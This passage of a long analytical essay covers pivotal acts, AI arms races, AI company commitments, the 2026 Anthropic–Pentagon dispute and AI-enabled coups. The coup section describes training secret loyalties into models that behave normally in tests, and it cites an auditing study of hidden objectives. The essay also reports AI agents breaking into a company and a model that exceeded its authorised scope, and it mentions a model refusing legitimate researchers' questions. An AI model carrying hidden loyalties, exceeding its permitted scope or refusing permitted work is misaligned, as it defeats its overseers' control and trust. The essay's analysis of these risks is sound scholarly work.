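Yudkowsky replied that this sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to be monitored. Another commenter pointed out that such a device might in practice be a missile, so a false alarm could mean an attack, and that the suspicious computer might be in China or Russia. These are serious problems with the example. Dividing the job among several governments would still involve force, but many of the countries involved would have agreed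 to the devices on their own territory, which a company acting alone couldn't claim. Countries that refused would be a problem under either plan.

Some critics reject the search for a single pivotal act. Their analogy is a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe by adding many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. Defenders of pivotal acts reply that modest measures must together be enough to stop dangerous AI, and that vague plans often obscure the fact that the measures fall short.

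### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose now

Yudkowsky and Soares now look to governments instead of a careful developer. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky argues that only a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware behind advanced AI would work. He thinks shutting down one company or one country's data centre would not change where the world is heading. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* quotes him as saying that some Anthropic employees are noticeably better than the rest of the field, but that this makes no difference and the law should treat every company the same.

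This proposal still relies on force. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says a ban would need monitoring and strict enforcement, since some governments might be reckless enough to proceed anyway. But a treaty sets out its rules in advance, so a country can avoid punishment by obeying them. Enforcement also doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence first. The main obstacle is that no coalition of governments currently wants to sign such a treaty.

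A company that used the pivotal act argument today to justify seeking decisive military advantage would be relying on a conclusion that the argument's best-known proponents no longer draw.

### The national argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the national argument in *Situational Awareness*. He claims that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or perhaps only a few months, would be militarily decisive. He also argues that China could win the race because it can make adequate chips, adds electricity supply much faster than the United States, and could steal the algorithms it lacks from poorly guarded American companies.

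He fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but a ruler with an army of obedient robots would not have to worry about a mutiny or a coup.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty on superintelligence would hold. Arms control in the 1980s left the two superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But a country that broke an agreement on superintelligence might need only a few months to gain power over everyone else. Each side would know this and fear that the other was about to cheat.

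He therefore wants the democracies to have a lead of about two years, partly for safety. A country that far ahead could pause for six months to make sure it could control its systems, while a country only two months ahead would probably feel unable to stop. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

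Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in October 2024. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits with countries that joined. According to the passage quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay opposing the plan, the coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition than fighting "a superior foe". Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position when the Soviet Union collapsed. His proposal is two years old, so it is better evidence of how a well-meaning executive can reach this conclusion than of what he would do now.

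Both proposals depend on the weaker side having no good alternative, though neither writer proposes conquest. China would have to accept the offer because it could not win, and then trust a much stronger United States to keep its promise. Aschenbrenner himself writes, in a warning about dictators, that anyone with this much power would find it hard to resist using it. The same concern applies to an American president.

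*The Hopium Wars* calls the plan a suicide race. It also notes that Amodei's call to scale AI quickly amounts to a call to race, and that tobacco and oil companies have likewise protected their profits with arguments against regulation. A financial interest in the conclusion doesn't make an argument wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to check the steps more carefully.

### The Manhattan Trap

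In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them. Someone who wants the United States to race has to believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres and chip factories before it was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three conditions under which the United States could avoid this danger:

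- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- It might hide how far it had got. This would be very difficult, because rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. But that requires a close race, in which nobody can afford to slow down for safety.

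The last condition is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants a two-year lead because it would leave time for caution, but a rival clearly two years behind has the strongest reason to attack and the most time to prepare. He recognises the danger of sabotage and says the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous". His proposed deal is meant to reduce that danger, but he would offer it only once America's victory was clear, and a frightened rival might act before then.

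A rival could also steal the technology, so the American project loses its lead if it guards its secrets badly. But perfect security gives rivals more reason to use force, because they can no longer catch up by stealing.

Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing imply that it is both more likely and more harmful. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. To give one country a decisive advantage before others caught up, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop and test methods of control.

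Even a system that obeyed its owners could damage the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the United States had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. A rushed and secret project would also give the public little chance to limit how the system was used.

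Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

With these scores, a country needs little trust to hold back. Let *q* be the probability that its rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine. This result depends heavily on the score of 2 for winning alone, which is low because of the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. The central disagreement is therefore about how good winning alone would be, since a leader who scored it at 11 would race even if the rival were certain to hold back, and the trust dilemma would become a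 prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. If the United States cares only about its own survival, it goes ahead. Inspections could reverse the decision if they reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10 per cent.

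It is uncertain whether inspections could do that. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make cheating easy to detect. But companies now sell their most capable systems to ordinary customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish a dangerous project from the next commercial product.

The paper is persuasive against someone who is confident that superintelligence will be decisive and assumes that winning is safe. It is less persuasive against a government that thinks a decisive advantage is merely possible and wants to avoid falling behind. That government has a case for building strong defences and its own AI industry, but not necessarily for an all-out race.

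### When several developers mean well

Suppose five developers can each decide alone whether to attempt a pivotal act, and that any attempt would be a disaster. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that an attempt would do good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten developers, it is about 65 per cent.

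The outcome depends on whichever of these developers is most optimistic, though none is malicious or unusually foolish. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It applies whenever several groups can each take an action that affects everyone and that the others can't undo.

Good intentions don't protect against the curse and can make a bid more likely. A selfish developer weighs its own gains against its own risks, and may decide that confronting every government in the world isn't worth it. A developer that believes it is saving humanity sees a much larger benefit for the same risks, so it may accept dangers that a selfish one would refuse.

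Real developers' mistakes are correlated, because developers read the same research and hire each other's staff. This lowers the chance that at least one of them will go wrong, but raises the chance that several will go wrong together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they had reached their conclusions independently.

Requiring three of the five developers to approve before anyone acts would cut the chance of the disastrous attempt from 41 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Requiring all five to approve could block an attempt that was necessary. If each developer had a 90 per cent chance of recognising the need, all five would agree only 59 per cent of the time. Any such rule also works only if developers consult each other and accept the result. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless and that time is short has little reason to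 do either.

The unilateralist's curse also supports part of the pivotal act argument. If several developers can build dangerous AI, the one most optimistic about its safety is likely to build it first, however cautious the others are. This gives a cautious developer a reason to intervene, though critics can cite the same curse as a reason to distrust that developer's judgement. A developer considering a bid for decisive advantage should therefore look at what other well-informed groups think. If they have similar evidence and goals but nearly all oppose the bid, that is evidence that the developer has made a mistake.

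### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which Bostrom uses as a comparison, is the closest precedent for a developer with a temporary lead in a technology that might let it dominate everyone else.

Bertrand Russell's reasoning at the time resembled the pivotal act argument. He expected that once several countries had the bomb, they would eventually fight a war that could destroy civilisation. He wanted the United States to use its monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, with a threat of war if it refused, and he thought Stalin would probably give in. John von Neumann considered war with the Soviet Union inevitable and favoured attacking early.

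The American government tried to negotiate. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mining. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed before any system of control was set up. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

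The Baruch Plan failed over a problem that Aschenbrenner's deal would also face. The United States wanted to keep its nuclear advantage until it could trust the others, and the Soviet Union didn't want to accept inspections while the United States had that advantage. *Situational Awareness* cites the later agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that a leader can enforce safety rules on the world. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated that treaty in the 1960s, when both had large arsenals, so it is better evidence that rivals can cooperate than that a winner can impose rules.

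The monopoly was also much weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In 1948 only about 30 of its aircraft could carry them, and a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble each bomb. In May 1949 a committee of American officers examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a Soviet surrender or seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to invade Western Europe.

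A shortage of bombs is therefore one plausible explanation of American restraint, and morality is another. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to atomic attacks, because he found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. Domestic politics also made a new war difficult. The public wanted its soldiers home, and the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. In 1950, when the navy secretary publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, the administration disowned his speech.

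American officials themselves gave more than one of these reasons. NSC-68, a secret review of strategy from April 1950, said that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union unacceptable, and that such an attack probably wouldn't force a surrender. All of the reasons weighed against attacking, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

Later events suggest that a shortage of bombs was not the whole explanation. By 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200. President Eisenhower's administration had considered preventive war and formally rejected it in 1954. But by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated, at least against America's allies in Europe, so the decision doesn't clearly show moral restraint either.

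The precedent is modest evidence that a democracy can have a dangerous lead and decline to use it. How far it applies to AI depends on what AI makes possible. If superintelligence were as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, the leader would not be short of weapons. Horror at mass killing, like Truman's, would restrain the leader less if it could disarm its rivals with little bloodshed, and a tired public would restrain it less if machines did most of the fighting. These restraints would remain much stronger if the advantage were smaller or more gradual.

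Another difference is that several AI companies and at least two governments might reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time. From 1945 to 1949 only one government could have started a nuclear war, so the unilateralist's curse hardly applied.

In the Manhattan Trap, Katzke and Futerman warn of both espionage and war. The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project fits the warning about espionage better. Stalin's spies stole information that his scientists used to build a bomb, and he did not attack American laboratories or factories. But the Soviet Union had no practical way to attack them, whereas China and Russia now have missiles and cyberweapons that could reach an American data centre.

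Russell's fear that the spread of nuclear weapons would lead to a civilisation-destroying war has not come true in the eight decades since. This is some evidence against starting a war to prevent a predicted catastrophe. It doesn't prove that the risk was small, because the world came close to nuclear war more than once. The case of AI may also differ, because an uncontrolled superintelligence might not be deterred as the Soviet government was.

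American officials also badly misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. An AI developer that remembered this might become more cautious about plans that depend on a long lead, or might decide that it had to act before it was ready.

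## What AI companies have done, and what governments can require of them

The United States government owned its atomic bombs, so it alone decided whether to threaten the Soviet Union with them. Today private companies build the most capable AI systems. Whether the first developer of superintelligence would seek a decisive advantage therefore depends on what the people running a company want, and on whether their government would let them make that decision.

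Outsiders cannot observe an executive's intentions, but they can see what a company has given up for its stated principles. Suppose 95 per cent of sincere companies and 90 per cent of insincere ones would publish a promise not to concentrate power. Seeing that promise multiplies the odds that a company is sincere by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Now suppose half of the sincere companies, but only a tenth of the insincere ones, would give up an important customer over the same principle. Seeing a company do so multiplies the odds by five. These percentages are invented, but they show why such sacrifices deserve more attention than charters.

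### OpenAI's founding documents

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, is an early version of the argument that a careful developer should win the race because someone will build advanced AI anyway.

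By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed billions of dollars and were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and wanted to be chief executive. In an email that September, published by OpenAI (2024), he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to "change quickly". He suggested a board of 12, or perhaps 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

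A week later two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. They told Musk it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over. He left OpenAI the following February and now runs a rival AI company.

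This exchange is better evidence than a public promise because Sutskever and Brockman had been afraid to raise the subject and risked losing Musk's money by doing so. Their objection also didn't depend on Musk having bad intentions. He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they worried that he would keep control anyway once the company made progress. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their own decisions, and that they hadn't seriously considered what success would mean because the thought seemed "so hubristic".

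However, OpenAI selected and redacted these emails while Musk was suing it, and they make him look power-hungry. There is little doubt that the central email is genuine, since it also came out in the court case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, but it is uncertain how typical it was. Sutskever and Brockman also had something to gain, since less control for Musk meant more for everyone else, although they offered to give up their own control and make themselves "easily firable".

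OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, turned some of these concerns into public commitments. The company promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Keeping this second promise would be very expensive, and taken literally it is the opposite of a bid for dominance. But OpenAI would decide which rivals were safe enough to help, and there is no public sign that it ever invoked the promise.

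In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave the promise out. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside for a safer competitor, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman wrote the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. He describes the danger clearly, but his remedy is also OpenAI's business model, and it is incomplete because the company always has its newest model before its customers do.

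OpenAI has rewritten its mission statement even more freely. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, reported that the 2024 version deleted almost everything except the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. A company that can change its principles this easily hasn't given outsiders much reason to rely on them.

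### Restraint in 2026

Of the year's main acts of restraint, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, probably required the least sacrifice. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to match it. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, and the evaluators might notice if executives began using an unreleased system for their own ends. The coordination proposals require no sacrifice until others accept them. A slowdown that everyone observed would also keep the leading companies in the lead, so they might support one out of self-interest.

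Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

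The change is what we would expect in a race. It also shows that companies can withdraw demanding promises as the time to keep them approaches. But a developer with a decisive advantage would, almost by definition, have a significant lead, and the new policy still allows for a pause in that case.

Both companies also restricted access to their strongest cyber capabilities. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which deployed its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. In September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. These restrictions reduce sales and probably prevent crimes. But they are poor evidence about whether a company seeks dominance, because the company keeps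 the capability for itself, and a company that planned to attack its rivals would also keep its best tools away from them.

OpenAI probably gave up more when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Anthropic had launched a new model a few days earlier, so shelving Astra meant losing sales in a close competition.

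This is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a loss to avoid releasing a system it can't control. But it also had selfish reasons, since its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and a senator had opened an inquiry. Even executives who wanted to dominate the world would shelve a disobedient model, because they would need one that followed their orders.

All these decisions came from companies with close competitors, customers who could leave, and a government able to punish them. None proves what the same people would do with a decisive lead, when competitors and customers would have much less influence over them.

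### Why a company would probably need a state

A company would find it harder to escape a government's control. Data centres stand on some country's territory and draw power from its grid, and the police can arrest the people who run them. A company also has no armed forces to act on what its AI discovers, as in the submarine example. A company seeking a decisive military advantage would therefore need a government's help, or at least its permission, unless perhaps its AI could defeat a modern army by surprise.

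OpenAI's founders seem to have expected government involvement early on. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI, and Brockman replied that he thought OpenAI must be a non-profit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, and eventually a "Government project (when: ??)".

A government that wants something from an AI company can buy it, or it can pressure, regulate or take over the company. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to buy what it wanted from Anthropic, then pressured the company and threatened to force it to comply when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

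### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

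These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no way to alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

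Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the same day Anthropic's weaker scaling policy took effect. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other.

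Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for departments that relied on it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help with the changeover. Hegseth then declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

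Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had demanded an approval role in operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had said officials would have to call it to request an exception to one of its two limits.

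Michael's conduct weakens the case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By the time of the ruling, the government was also discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work. Lin found it hard to see why officials would do this with a company they really believed might sabotage them.

The Pentagon still has a serious argument about who should be in charge, but it is an argument for buying from someone else and doesn't explain why contractors had to stop using Claude for unrelated work. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. A commander who has to call a company for permission during an attack could lose lives,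 and most people would rather have an elected government make military decisions than a chief executive. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to change suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

A government can do far more damage to a company by scaring away its other customers than by cancelling its own orders. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, whereas Anthropic gave evidence that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

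In court, the Justice Department retreated from part of Hegseth's ban. It said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. But the formal designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

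| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin had provisionally blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that it was entitled to a permanent injunction.

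The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active conflict, MeriTalk reports. In September the majority upheld the designation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

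The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might therefore produce a model that refused tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence included a time Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

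On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

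Few AI developers have sacrificed as much for their stated limits as Anthropic did by refusing, which strongly suggests that the company meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The refusal doesn't suggest that Anthropic opposes American military dominance, since the company was willing to support offensive cyber operations and Amodei had argued in 2024 that democracies should seek military superiority.

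If the Washington ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude any AI developer as a supplier because the developer's safety restrictions might interfere with the Pentagon's work, even if the developer acted in good faith. The ruling doesn't let the government force the developer to remove those restrictions. That would require a law like the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but didn't.

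### From influence to control

An outright takeover would face legal obstacles too. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president would therefore probably need a law that allowed the takeover of an AI company. Congress passed a similar law in 1946, the Atomic Energy Act, which put the production of nuclear material under federal ownership.

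A government might not need to own an AI company to direct it. Officials can decide which staff get security clearances, which chips a company may export and which data centres may connect to the grid. The owners could keep their shares while officials gained more and more influence over what the company's AI system was for.

The US government is also building its own AI capacity. In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for training AI models and running research agents. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but unlike the Manhattan Project, the mission relies on companies that also sell their systems to the public. Over time it could make the government less dependent on any one company's consent.

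Regulation has been much lighter. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies gave up little by signing, so the accord is weak evidence of their intentions. A good auditor might still discover a dangerous capability before the public did.

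Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees superintelligence largely as a national security matter. Neither step amounts to nationalisation, but if a company and the government disagreed about whether to use a decisive lead, the government would probably prevail unless the company's AI was already powerful enough to resist it. The intentions of whoever runs the government may therefore matter more than the company's charter.

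### Seizing a state from within

State control is reassuring only if the state remains accountable. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize its own country. The group might be a head of state and a few allies, senior officers, or the leaders of an AI company. They identify three ways AI would help such a group.

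AI could replace soldiers who might refuse an order, which Aschenbrenner also fears from a Chinese victory. It could also replace the officials a president would need to cancel an election. A president could at first present this openly as ordinary military modernisation.

Someone with access to training could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves one person when the opportunity comes. If the army, the police and other agencies all bought systems from the same developer, a single act of tampering could affect all of them. A system that helped design its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. The plotters might not need most of the army, since some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

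Exclusive access is the third danger. If AI could do the work of top strategists, hackers and weapons designers, a few people with sole access to the best system would in effect have a huge expert staff that nobody else could use. They could use it to find weaknesses in the government's computer networks or plan how to neutralise their opponents. They would be most dangerous in the months before other people had comparable systems, so a secret or highly centralised project would make the problem worse.

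These are predictions about how capable systems could be misused, and a coup could still fail if, for example, staff leaked the plan or a rival agency kept control of enough weapons to resist. Armed forces also still rely heavily on people, which limits the danger from machines that never refuse an order. Some evidence suggests that auditors can find hidden aims in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams tried to discover a hidden objective deliberately trained into a model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its training data, did not. That is encouraging for inspectors with full access, but much less so for a government that only buys the finished product.

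Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. They also recommend that military AI obey the law and that no single official control too much of it.

Their argument changes how the Pentagon dispute looks, because mass surveillance of citizens and weapons that need no human soldiers are useful abroad, but a leader would also want them for a coup at home. Anthropic's two limits therefore address a real danger, though a company with a veto over the army would be dangerous too. Neither the company nor the president should have sole control, so there is reason to involve courts, legislators and independent auditors before anyone gains a decisive lead.

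### What is known about Chinese aims

The Chinese government's best-known AI plan, announced in 2017, aims to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Musk responded to a newspaper report on the plan by saying that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". In August 2025 Beijing published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. China has also been open about the military purpose. Its 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. None of these documents describes a plan to win a race to superintelligence and impose China's will on everyone else. That is only modest evidence that no such plan exists, because a government that had one would have good reason to keep it secret.

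Some Chinese companies want to build very powerful AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In 2025, Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. These are statements of ambition, like OpenAI's charter, and are about as easy to make.

DeepSeek gives up an advantage by publishing its models for anyone to run, since competitors can copy them. A company seeking exclusive power would be unlikely to publish its best system. But publication also helps a company that is behind attract users and engineers, and DeepSeek might stop if it took the lead. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The accusation comes from a rival government, but such help would not be unusual, since American companies have done a lot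 of work for the Pentagon.

The intentions of Chinese executives probably matter less than those of American executives, because Chinese executives have less power to act on them. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and no Chinese company could expect to criticise the military publicly, sue it and win in even one court. The main question for China is therefore what the Communist Party's leaders would do with a decisive advantage.

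The United States and China have cooperated a little. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, which commits neither side to much. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as Axios and the Express Tribune reported.

A Chinese official who applied the same test to the United States would find an AI executive who had called for military superiority, a presidential order that invoked the Manhattan Project, and a defence secretary who punished a company for limiting what the military could do with its system. The official might reasonably conclude that American companies' promises of restraint would not bind the American government.

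## What an answer-only system would still let its owner do

A company can rewrite its promise not to seek dominance, and a government can override it. Some researchers would therefore restrict the AI system itself, so that whoever ends up in charge of it has less power to misuse. One restriction is to make the system an oracle, which can only answer questions. Whether this would prevent a bid for decisive military advantage depends on how much of the work is finding answers. In this section, the developer is a government whose armed forces could act on the answers.

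A bid for dominance involves research, planning, production, cyber operations and command of forces. A sufficiently capable agent could do most of this work itself. An answer-only system would leave people some of the work in each area, but much more in some areas than in others.

### Research

An oracle could do nearly all of the thinking. In the search for submarines, it could recommend the next experiment, but people would have to take the instruments to sea and report the results. An agent could operate an automated laboratory and start the next experiment overnight.

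Mathematics needs no experiments, so it shows how far written answers can go. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematicians had not verified the collection when it came out, and the model may have used tools that a strict oracle would lack. But anyone can use a correct proof, however it was produced. Even if only a tenth of the manuscripts are correct and important, that would be more than 70 results.

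Some mathematics has direct military uses, because the security of many codes depends on problems that mathematicians believe are hard. Most weapons also need measurements, materials and tests, so an owner who has the system's advice can still be far from building one.

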